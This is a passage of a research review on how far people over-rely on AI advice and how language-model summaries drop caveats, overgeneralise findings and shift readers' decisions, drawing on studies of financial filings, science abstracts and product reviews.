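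Both percentages understate how readily people followed wrong advice. Judging by the number of trials, they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the AI was right in about half of those. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, which includes only those trials, gives almost the same figures after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

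The difference may still be due more to skill at the task than to military training. In the practice round, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing loses little by switching to the AI's answer. The statistical model adjusts for skill, but only roughly, because each person saw only five practice aircraft.

The cadets' advantage could also be larger than it looks, because wrong advice can mislead only people who started with the right answer, and a larger share of the cadets than of the public did. If first answers in the main task were as accurate as during practice, wrong advice turned about 10% of the cadets' right answers into wrong ones, and about 35% of the public's.

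Other differences between the groups are harder to adjust for. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The public sample came from nine countries, and more of its members were women. Cadets took part through a course, for a small amount of extra credit, and expect to use such systems in combat. They may have tried harder, as Shaw and Nave's participants did when they had money at stake.

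Kahn and colleagues also report that the groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. But only about half of the recommendations were right, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected nearly nine in ten of the right ones. The count more likely includes people who already had the right answer and kept it, so the result is weak evidence about under-reliance.

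Evidence from working professionals is mixed. Goddard and colleagues concluded that experience may reduce over-reliance but does not eliminate it, while Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in novices and experts alike. In the 1998 cockpit study, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues), pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, but performance did not change significantly when the experimenters made pilots accountable. The pilots who felt accountable may have been careful to begin with.

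The same pilots often remembered seeing cues they would have expected but that had not been there. If executives do this too, a director may sincerely report that she checked the figures behind an AI summary when she only expected them to be there. Surveys that ask directors whether they verify AI output would then overstate how often they do.

Expertise can also fade if people stop using it. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. This is only one study, and it involved images rather than reports, but a manager who no longer reads the underlying analysis may likewise become worse at noticing when a summary of it looks wrong.

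An executive's expertise helps her most when the wrong advice conflicts with something she knows. If an AI told her that her largest competitor had left the country, she would probably question it, just as a cadet could compare the aircraft with the guide. She is much less likely to catch a wrong figure for a market she has never worked in, because she has nothing to compare it with.

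## What is lost when a language model shortens a document?

When a language model shortens a document, it can invent facts, omit facts or caveats, shift the emphasis or state a finding too broadly. Good models now seldom invent facts when they summarise, but the other errors are harder to rule out. In the most direct test, AI models making investment judgements from company filings changed their judgement 31.5% of the time when they read an AI summary instead of the full filing, compared with 7.0% when they read the full filing again.

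### Five kinds of error

Suppose the executive with the market report had received a bad summary of it. The errors might look like this:

| Error | In the report | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The largest competitor has 40% of the market | The largest competitor has left the country |
| Omitted fact | The product needs a licence, which takes 18 months to get | Nothing about a licence |
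| Lost caveat | Trial customers used the product every week, but they got it free | Trial customers used the product every week |
| Shifted emphasis | Three pages on growth and 40 on regulation | Six points on growth and one on regulation |
| Over-general claim | 60 customers in the capital preferred the product to their old one | Customers prefer the product |

These categories overlap, because a caveat is also a fact and dropping one is an omission. But dropping a caveat also changes the meaning of something the summary keeps. A summary that leaves out the licence gives the executive an incomplete picture, whereas one that leaves out the words "but they got it free" makes the trial look better than it was.

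LeCompte, in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, describes a simpler division from a 2026 paper by the finance researchers William Grieser, Anthony Cookson, Maryam Fathollahi and Eshwar Venugopal, "LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error". The paper distinguishes errors of omission, where the model leaves out something in the text, from errors of injection, where it adds something that was not there. (Both are the model's errors, unlike the reader's omission error described earlier.) Grieser and colleagues had four models summarise the risk sections of annual reports and the transcripts of earnings calls for S&P 500 companies between 2005 and 2024. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, all much less capable than today's best.

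The word "systematic" in their title matters because many random omissions would cancel out when an investor compared hundreds of companies. If a model tended to drop the same kind of risk every time, the errors would not cancel out, and reading more summaries would not help her.

Several checks of language models' output have found little invented information, though invention is probably the error that executives have heard most about. For *SciZoom* (2026), two specialists checked 223 statements that a language model had drawn from 50 research papers against those papers. The papers fully supported 91.7% of the statements and partly supported the rest. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, which tested GPT-5 and other models on research into microbes that cause cancer, also found few inventions, mostly from smaller models. Omissions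 were more frequent, but most reflected a different choice of emphasis or detail rather than a misunderstanding.

AI summaries can omit uncertainty much more often than they state something false. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) examined AI summaries of dialogues that contained an unresolved ambiguity. Of those summaries, 62.5% presented the matter as settled, but only 5.0% contained the wrong interpretation. Someone checking them for false statements would have found few errors.

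Doubts that people express informally may be especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges. Formal hedges became more frequent in some conditions, but not by enough to offset the loss. Many conversational hedges are only verbal habits, so losing them may do no harm. But a sales director who tells a meeting "I guess they'll renew" may be unsure, and the AI-written minutes may leave out the "I guess".

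Emphasis is harder to measure, because two careful readers can disagree about what matters. An analyst at FutureSearch compared AI summaries of annual reports from every company in the S&P 500 with long-term forecasts of the companies' results. He found that the summaries looked excellent but missed critical information and leaned towards describing the business and its strategy. This is one practitioner's judgement about one use, but the failure is plausible because a company's account of its strategy is usually prominent, well written and of little help in forecasting its profits.

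### How accurate sentences can support the wrong decision

Suppose a report gives eight reasons to launch a product and eight to wait, and a summary has room for six. The summary could list five reasons to launch and one to wait, and still be accurate in every sentence. Someone who checked each sentence against the report would find no errors, because this check covers only what the summary includes and would miss the seven omitted reasons to wait.

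On an earnings call, managers at Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, said that Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system, could bring new business, but that the opportunity was fluid and impossible to quantify yet. They also said that the losses already recorded on older helicopter and missile programmes did not rule out further losses. One AI summary reduced the Golden Dome discussion to "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside" and left out the warning about the older programmes. A second summary, by another model, kept both qualifications. An AI model rated the outlook for the shares as neutral when it read either the full transcript or the second summary, but concluded that the shares would probably rise when it read the first.

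The sentence about Golden Dome is a possible reading of what the managers said, but it leaves out the uncertainty. To detect this kind of failure, a researcher has to compare the decisions that the summary and its source lead to. A summary has high information fidelity if it supports the same decision as its source.

### The study of filings and earnings calls

The Lockheed Martin example comes from *When Summaries Distort Decisions* by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026). (They are not the Lee and colleagues who surveyed office workers.) They collected 300 quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, for the first three quarters of the 2025 financial year. From each filing they took the section where managers discuss the company's results.

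A language model then reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote the summaries used for the main results. Two other small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the decision-makers. Each read either the full document or the summary and gave probabilities that the return over the next quarter would be below −5% (bear), between −5% and 5% (neutral), or above 5% (bull). They read each text three times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

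#### Two measures of change

In this study, a decision flipped if the summary and the source led to different most probable outcomes. Total variation distance measures how far the probabilities moved, whether or not the decision flipped. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

distance = ½ × (|change in bear| + |change in neutral| + |change in bull|)

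Suppose the source leads to probabilities of 0.2 for bear, 0.2 for neutral and 0.6 for bull, and the summary leads to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2), or 0.3. The decision also changes from bull to neutral. The formula halves the sum because any probability taken from one outcome is added to another, so the sum counts each change twice. A distance of 0 means the probabilities are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

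The two measures can give conflicting results. A move from 0.10, 0.44 and 0.46 to 0.10, 0.46 and 0.44 is a flip with a distance of only 0.02, while a move from 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 has a distance of 0.3 but no flip. An investor deciding how much to buy would care much more about the second move.

#### What the summaries changed

A model can give a different answer when it reads the same text twice, so the researchers first measured how often that happened. When the model reread the full source, it changed 7.0% of its decisions on filings and 5.7% on calls. When it read the ordinary summary instead, it changed 31.5% of its decisions on filings and 24.9% on calls.

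| Decisions that flipped | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full source, read again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summaries by two models, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary written to preserve context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Audited choice between two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The ordinary summary therefore flipped roughly 24 more decisions per 100 filings than rereading did, and 19 more per 100 calls. The average distance was also about three times as large with the summary, at 0.153 versus 0.050 for filings and 0.128 versus 0.041 for calls.

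The researchers varied summary length from 5 to 40 bullet points on a subset of 150 documents. The longer summaries moved the probabilities less, but flips stayed well above the rate for rereading.

The decision also depended on which model wrote the summary. When four models summarised the same documents, summaries from any two of them led to the same decision about 75% of the time. Some models tended to push particular companies towards bear and others towards bull. Two managers who use different AI tools may therefore get different impressions of the same document without knowing it.

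#### Was missing context the cause?

The researchers suspected that the summaries kept the main results but dropped the information needed to interpret them. To test this, they broke the filings into individual facts and had a language model sort them into three groups. Headline facts gave the main results, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts helped interpret those results, for instance by showing that the rise came from a single large order. Boilerplate was background or legal text.

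Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the ordinary summaries. At that rate, a summary of 20 facts has about two context facts, when it would have about five if it kept the filings' proportions. Summaries of the shorter earnings calls mostly preserved the context.

The instructions may partly explain this fall. The ordinary prompt told the model to select the 20 most material facts and put exactly one in each bullet point. Under those rules, "revenue rose 12%" and "because of one large order" would take up two of the 20 bullet points, and the second is easier to drop. A manager who asks for a one-page summary sets no such rules, so her summary might keep more.

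The researchers then took the filing summaries that had flipped a decision and added back some of the missing facts. Restoring context facts brought back the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. Adding text of any kind therefore reversed some flips, but adding context reversed about twice as many. For earnings calls the gap was narrower, at 33% against 19% to 27%.

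I think this is good evidence that missing context causes some of the flips, but it leaves most of them unexplained, since 63% of the flipped decisions on filings stayed flipped after the context was restored. The researchers also didn't test restoring only the missing headline facts, so the experiment doesn't show that losing context does more harm than losing headlines. And the model that sorted the facts was instructed to label a fact as context only if removing it would change how a decision-maker read a headline, so the context facts were selected partly for their expected importance.

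#### What reduced the flips

The simplest remedy was to change the prompt, telling the summariser that someone would make an investment judgement from the bullet points alone and asking it to keep the comparisons, explanations and caveats that gave each figure its meaning. Flips on filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. The reduction was about 12 percentage points with Gemini as the decision-maker (95% confidence interval 5 to 18) and about 9 with Claude (3 to 15). For earnings calls, where the ordinary summaries had lost less context, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

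This prompt contained instructions to include caveats, but not mechanically, and to preserve the direction and strength of the source's overall message. We therefore can't tell how much a manager would gain just by adding "include the caveats" to her request.

The second remedy was an audit, in which an AI agent chose between two summaries of the document, one by GPT-5.4-mini and one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both written using the better prompt. The agent looked for points on which the summaries differed, searched the source for the relevant words and read short passages around them. After at least four such checks, it chose the summary that exaggerated less or, if they were about equal, the one that covered more. It was not allowed to edit the summary it chose, because in early trials the agent's edits had tended to make summaries worse.

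The audit reduced flips to 19.5% for filings and 19.9% for calls. Both rates were better than with the ordinary summary, although for calls the improvement was statistically clear with only one of the two decision-makers. The audit was not clearly better than the improved prompt alone, so most of the gain on filings seems to come from the prompt, with the audit perhaps adding a little. However, the Lockheed Martin case shows that the audit can catch problems the improved prompt doesn't prevent, because the model that wrote the misleading summary had already received that prompt. An audited summary cost only a few cents, so the price would not stop a company from trying it on important documents.

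Even after the audit, decisions flipped about three times as often as they did on rereading.

#### AI models made every decision

No human took part in these decisions, so 31.5% is not an estimate of how often executives would change their minds. The two models were told to ignore what they already knew about the company. A director who has followed the company for years might remember a caveat that the summary left out, or might be so sure of her view that neither the filing nor the summary would change it.

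The comparison with the full source would also be different for a person. The models had the whole filing available each time, but a tired director reading 100 pages may miss the same caveat that the summary left out. She might also reach different conclusions on two readings more often than the models, which did so 7.0% of the time. People could therefore lose more or less from a summary than the models did. The next section covers experiments with human readers.

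A flip also isn't necessarily a mistake, because the judgement based on the full document could be wrong. Lee and colleagues did compare forecasts with actual share returns in a commercial forecasting product, measuring how well the predicted ranking of companies matched the real one. The audited summaries improved this score by 8.3% over the full documents and by 23.8% over ordinary summaries, which implies that ordinary summaries scored about 13% below the full documents. So a good summary may help a forecasting system more than the full text, perhaps because it removes distractions. The paper gives only relative changes, without the underlying scores or margins of error, so it is hard to know how much the improvements would be worth to an investor.

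### Over-general claims in science summaries

The clearest evidence on over-general claims comes from science, where researchers can compare a summary's wording with a carefully worded original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were summaries of abstracts, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles. The researchers looked for three ways in which a summary could be broader than its source:

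- It could replace a claim about a particular group with one about a whole category. Linguists call such statements generics. "Children like sweets" is a generic because it does not specify how many children do.
- It could change the past tense to the present. "The treatment was effective" describes one trial, but "the treatment is effective" covers future patients as well.
- It could turn a finding into a recommendation, for instance by advising doctors to use a treatment when the original only described its results.

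One summary described the drug dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original reported only that two specific doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. The summary left out the length of the trial and made a claim about safety that went well beyond the original conclusion.

The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves did.

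| Summaries with a broad conclusion, out of 100 | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Across all the tests, six of the ten models broadened conclusions by a statistically significant amount, and none of the Claude models did. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore suggest using Claude to summarize science. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost as many broad summaries as ChatGPT-4.5 (40 versus 41), though only ChatGPT-4.5's result was statistically significant. The evidence for choosing Claude comes mainly from its older versions.

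Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions, nearly doubling the odds overall. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may have the same effect as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The prompt in the filings study worked much better, perhaps because it specified what to keep. A request to avoid inaccuracies doesn't identify "26 weeks" as an important detail. However, the two studies used different models and documents, so the prompts may not explain the difference in results.

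Human experts did better at the same task. For 100 full articles, the researchers compared AI summaries with ones that specialists had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, and the AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion compared with the experts' summaries. However, these experts were writing for other specialists, and less expert writers, such as a marketing department, might have done worse than the AI.

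Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That description is a little too broad, because Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether a summary's claims were broader than the original's and did not judge whether the broader claims were false. They also counted trivial and serious changes alike. For example, they list a summary that changed a finding that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to a statement that it does not increase them, which would mislead few people.

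The original can also be too broad. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion, which a faithful summary would have repeated.

### Do newer models do better?

Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025, and the models they used are now old. The closest tests of newer models measure only related problems, but the results give little reason to assume that the problem Peters and Chin-Yee found has gone away.

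Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people and two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate scientific conclusions. Compared with most scientists, non-scientists rated generic statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" as more credible and more widely applicable, and the chatbots rated them higher still. This may be one reason why models write such statements, but the chatbots were rating single sentences, not summarising anything. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of medical evidence. In one case, its answer stated that there had been no randomised trials of an operation but still concluded that the operation worked.

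Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested GPT-6 Astra and other leading models on a task closer to a manager's. He asked them whether anyone had already studied a particular research question, then checked their claims about the papers they cited. On 40 questions from newly accepted papers, the models described a cited paper as answering or nearly answering the question 43 times, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong. When asked to check the papers separately, the models rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions.

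The models could therefore recognise most of their own exaggerations but still made them in ordinary answers. Okumura similarly found that a short follow-up question restored the caution that models had left out of their business advice. Zyskind also found that more capable models were better at judging whether a question was open, but showed a larger gap between what they judged and what they plainly stated. A manager can't assume the next version of her AI tool will fix this.

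General tests of summary quality also show weaknesses that the models' fluent prose can hide. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. Human raters, who did not know which summary was which, ranked the human one higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, but found GPT's and Claude's more coherent. The models' summaries were also longer relative to their sources, so a lack of space does not explain why they were less informative. An executive who judges summaries by how well they read may therefore overrate the models' summaries, because coherence is their strongest quality.

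### Summaries of summaries

A document may go through several rounds of summary before a company makes a decision. For example, an AI might summarize an analyst's report for the product team, which draws on that summary in a proposal. Someone then condenses the proposal for the board papers, and a director has a chatbot summarize those.

Suppose a caveat has an 80% chance of surviving each of three stages. Its chance of surviving all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the decision depends on two such caveats that survive independently of each other, the chance that both reach the director is about 26%. These numbers are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that a caveat is equally likely to survive each stage. A caveat that has already survived two summaries may be unusually prominent, and so more likely to survive the third. If half of all caveats always survived and the other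 half had a 60% chance at each stage, the average survival rate at the first stage would still be 80%, but about 61% would survive all three.

The underlying problem is that each stage works only from the one before. *ConCise* (2026) makes the point formally for AI systems that keep rewriting a running summary as they search for information. Once a rewrite drops an early fact, later rewrites can't restore it unless the system happens to find it again. Likewise, if the product team's summary leaves out the warning on page 87, even carefully prepared board papers will lack it unless someone opens the report.

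Experiments show how far a text can drift when language models process it repeatedly, although none of them tested the chain a board paper goes through. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times. One text was a news story about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock caused an explosion. No company would put a document through 100 rounds, but the lorry had already become a bus by the tenth. Texts drifted much less through French than through Thai, and stricter prompts also reduced the drift.

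*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested better models on editing. After 20 rounds of edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. That is an average of about 1.4% of the remaining content per round, but the errors were rare and severe, so a manager who spot-checked one round could easily find nothing wrong.

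Repeated processing can also remove the signs that show readers which statements to doubt. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system in which one AI agent interviewed a person, another extracted the information, and a third answered questions about it. Each hand-off lost or distorted information, and the final answers expressed equal confidence in inferences, uncertain claims and facts the person had stated.

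One way to limit the loss is to write every summary from the original document rather than from the previous summary. In the illustration above, the caveat would then have to survive one stage instead of three, and its chance of reaching the director would rise from 51% to 80%.

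## Do AI summaries change what their readers decide?

AI summaries can change decisions, at least those of shoppers answering hypothetical questions. In one experiment, participants said they would buy a product in 84% of cases after reading a misleadingly positive AI summary of a review, compared with 52% after reading the review itself. In another, a summary changed people's opinions most when they read it before any reviews, and many seemed not to notice its effect. Researchers do not seem to have run a comparable experiment on executives.

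### How often summaries change the tone of a review

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues had six language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters CNN and NPR. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26.42% of cases.

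In the first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, summaries from four models changed the tone 21.86% of the time on average. After a peer reviewer asked about other models, the researchers added Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, whose summaries changed the tone 35.5% of the time on average, raising the average for all six to 26.42%. The two additions were the newest models in the study, so the results give no sign that the problem was fading. But all six models are now old and most were small for their time, so a company would be unlikely to use any of them on its board papers today.

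Some of the changes are probably labelling mistakes. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of 500 reviews matched the star ratings 92% of the time. If a labeller gets 8% of texts wrong and its mistakes are independent, its labels for a review and a perfectly faithful summary will differ about 15% of the time (2 × 0.08 × 0.92). Three of the six models seemed to change the tone of Amazon reviews about that often. Labelling mistakes probably cause fewer differences than this, because the labeller will often make the same mistake on a review and its summary, but they are unlikely to cause none.

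A good summary can also get a different label from the original review. One customer praised a tablet's apps and appearance, then complained about its storage and said they were returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative, so the pair counts as a change in tone. Yet the summary mentioned the good points, the bad points and the return, and a shopper could reasonably want to know about the return most.

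One peer reviewer made a similar objection and added that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep its writer's sentiment, and that people could not write as many summaries as companies produce with language models. The second point holds for Amazon, but an executive often has someone on her staff who could write the summary, so she would want to know whether the person or the model distorts more.

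### Are the summaries too positive?

*How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a UC San Diego press release, attributes the change in buying to a positive framing that language models introduce. The detailed results in the first version of the paper do not show a general positive slant. The most common change in the Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral.

| Share of review summaries that changed the tone | Towards positive | Towards negative | From neutral or negative all the way to positive |
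|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 3.8% |

(The first two columns add up the changes in each direction, including changes to and from neutral.)

For three of the models, changes that made reviews sound better and changes that made them sound worse nearly cancelled out, while Phi-3 Mini mostly made reviews sound worse. About two-thirds to four-fifths of each model's changes ended at neutral.

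*Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on AI summaries of hotel reviews, separately reports that the summaries were more positive than the reviews on average, and that the gap was widest for low-quality hotels and for hotels with few reviews. A tendency to moderate opinions might explain part of both this result and the camera result, since it would make a bad hotel sound better and a good camera sound worse. A model that moderated a board paper could turn a strong warning into a mild one.

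### The buying test

For the buying test, Alessa and colleagues chose summaries in which a model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Participants (70, according to UC San Diego) read either reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or summaries of those reviews, and said whether they would buy the products.

The paper's abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points between 84% and 52%. The relative increase is about 60%, so the abstract understates the result. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the unrounded figures, 83.7% and 52.3%. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading the summary.

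Seventy people is a small sample, although each seems to have made several choices. If the two groups were about equal in size, the reported chi-squared of 78 implies roughly 700 choices, or ten per person. The test treats those choices as independent, which overstates how certain the result is. But even if each person's ten choices counted as one observation, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

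The cause of the gap is less clear. The researchers compared misleading summaries with original reviews and describe no third group that read accurate summaries. Some of the effect may therefore come from the format, because a short, tidy paragraph could make a product more appealing than a long, rambling review with the same complaints.

The 32-point increase in buying is also better read as the effect that a seriously misleading summary can have than as the effect of an average one. In the first version of the paper, only about 4% of the summaries of Amazon reviews turned a neutral or negative review positive. If only those summaries affected buying, and each had the full effect, summaries would raise buying by about 1.3 percentage points across all reviews (0.04 × 32). Summaries that made products sound worse would offset some of that.

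### Does it matter whether people read the summary first?

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested summaries and reviews on the same readers. They preregistered the experiment by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. The 278 participants, all US residents, imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and bin bags.

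Participants evaluated each product in three stages. They first saw its picture and description from Amazon, then read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and finally read whichever they had not yet seen. After each stage they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, both on five-point scales. Whether the summary or the reviews came first was chosen at random for each participant and stayed the same for all four products.

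The researchers took Amazon's own AI summaries and wrote an opposite version of each by hand. Customers found the camera's autofocus fast in one version and slow in the other. Both versions covered the same features, so any difference in their effects came from the verdict. The reviews were also either favourable or unfavourable, and every participant saw all four combinations.

Participants' attitudes moved towards the summary by an average of 0.64 points, and their intention to buy by 0.61. Those averages conceal large differences:

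| Movement in attitude towards the summary (points) | Summary read before reviews | Summary read after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

(These figures follow from the coefficients in Wang and colleagues' statistical model, for a participant whose previous rating was average.)

A negative summary shown first therefore shifted participants' ratings about five times as far as a positive one in the same position. Shoppers are known to give more weight to bad reviews than to good ones, which may fully explain the difference. But participants had already read the seller's description, and if it had won them over, a positive summary had little room to raise their ratings. People inside a company also tend to present their proposals favorably, so an AI summary that exaggerates a proposal's weaknesses could do more to change an executive's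 mind than one that exaggerates its strengths.

Wang and colleagues interpret the effect of order as anchoring, the tendency for people's later judgements to stay close to the first information they receive. Anchoring could explain why summaries had more than twice as much influence when they came first, but not why reviews moved people about equally far in either position. If people had anchored on whichever source came first, reviews should have had less effect when they came second.

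The researchers had also expected summaries to be more influential than reviews overall, but they were not. When the two agreed, there was no clear difference in their influence. When they conflicted, the reviews moved attitudes by about 1.4 points and the summaries by about 0.7, averaged over both reading orders. In those cases, 46% of attitude ratings did not change after the summary, compared with 23% after the reviews. People who read a misleading summary could recover from it if they then read the reviews.

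Wang and colleagues asked participants whether they had all the information necessary to decide. When the summary and the reviews agreed, 89.3% said they did, and 80.6% still said so when one praised the product and the other condemned it.

### Do readers notice the influence?

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. Reviews ranked well above the other two, and one participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Summaries ranked no higher than the seller's description.

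For about 28% of purchase ratings, the summary had moved the participant further than the reviews had, but the participant ranked the reviews as more helpful. Participants made the opposite mistake, giving the summary too much credit, in about 5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them. They doubt that making people more sceptical of AI would help, since these participants were already sceptical.

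That conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on order. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they asked about helpfulness, which is different from influence. Someone who reads a damning summary and then four damning reviews may change her rating only once, after the summary, and still sensibly say that the reviews helped her more because they confirmed the summary in detail.

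The figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that the summary had the larger influence in 27% to 28% of cases, but adding the cases where participants correctly ranked the summary higher would bring the share to nearly 39%. The two calculations may treat ties differently. Either way, most of the mistakes were in the same direction.

Both this and the pilots' false memories in the 1998 cockpit study are reasons to be careful with directors' own accounts of how they use AI summaries.

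### Do summaries change what people go on to read?

Readers who check the source could catch a bad summary, so it matters whether people who have a summary still open the source. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a social science search engine, which thirty people used both with and without an AI summary of the top five results. With the summary available, they clicked on slightly fewer results and reworded their searches slightly less often. They also tended to report a lighter workload, more satisfaction and more confidence in their decisions, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

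A study of this size could easily miss a real effect. With 30 people who each try both versions of the search engine, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Participants also rarely expanded the summary to read it in full, so the two versions can't have differed much for many of them. The results are compatible with summaries having either no effect or a modest effect on what people read.

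Before the experiment, three of the researchers checked ten summaries that GPT-4o mini had written and judged five correct, four partly correct and one incorrect. Two of the faulty summaries left out at least one of the five search results, so a user who relied on such a summary to decide what to open could miss a relevant study.

### What can shoppers tell us about executives?

In these experiments, participants adopted the AI summary's verdict even though they ranked the summary as unhelpful, and even for something as familiar as bin bags. This makes it hard to argue that people simply discount AI summaries, and there is no obvious reason why executives would be different.

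The effect may be smaller for executives. The shoppers risked no money and most had no special knowledge, whereas an executive may know the market well and will have to answer for the result. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers when they had a bonus and feedback. An executive whose job is at risk might likewise read a summary more sceptically than someone paid $2.50 for a ten-minute survey.

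Wang and colleagues showed every participant four short reviews, so everyone who read a misleading summary also saw some of the evidence behind it. The executive with the 120-page market report sees the evidence only if she decides to open the report and finds time to read it. Until then, she is in the position of a participant who has read the summary but not yet the reviews, which is when negative summaries had their greatest effect.

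The distortions also differ. Wang and colleagues reversed a summary's verdict, and Alessa and colleagues picked cases where the tone had changed completely. A business summary is more likely to keep the report's overall message but drop a caveat. That might matter less than reversing every judgement, but it is also harder for the reader to notice. A participant who read that the camera was terrible and then found four happy customers knew that something was wrong. An executive who turned to page 87 of the market report would find nothing that contradicted the summary.

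A rating is also different from a decision. A half-point shift on a five-point scale might not change an executive's choice, or it might change the outcome of a close vote.

### The missing experiment

To find out how summaries affect executives' decisions, researchers would have to give real executives a realistic decision and randomly vary what they read. With the market report, one group would receive all 120 pages, a second would receive a one-page summary that includes the warning about the free trial, and a third would receive the same summary without the warning. Independent experts would agree beforehand on whether the warning should change the decision, so that the researchers could tell whether a changed decision was harmful.

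Comparing the second and third groups would measure the effect of the omission, and comparing the first and second would measure the effect of shortening the report without losing anything decisive. The first group is essential because executives with the full report may skim it and also miss page 87. If they approve the launch as often as the third group does, the summary hasn't made the company's decisions worse than they already were.

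The two summary groups should also be able to open the full report with a click, and the researchers should record who does. Withholding the report would exaggerate the summary's effect, and telling people to check the summary would hide whether they do so unprompted, which is the behaviour of most interest. The researchers should also ask each executive how confident she is and what she based her decision on, to test whether Wang and colleagues' finding about unnoticed influence holds for people who make such decisions professionally.

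Recruitment would be the main obstacle. If 60% of executives approved the launch after reading the complete summary and 75% after reading the incomplete one, researchers would need about 150 people in each of the three groups, or 450 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need only about 30 per group to detect an effect as large as the one in the buying test. The business panels that Yotzov and colleagues used are large enough for either number, although reading a long report takes a busy person much more effort than answering a survey.

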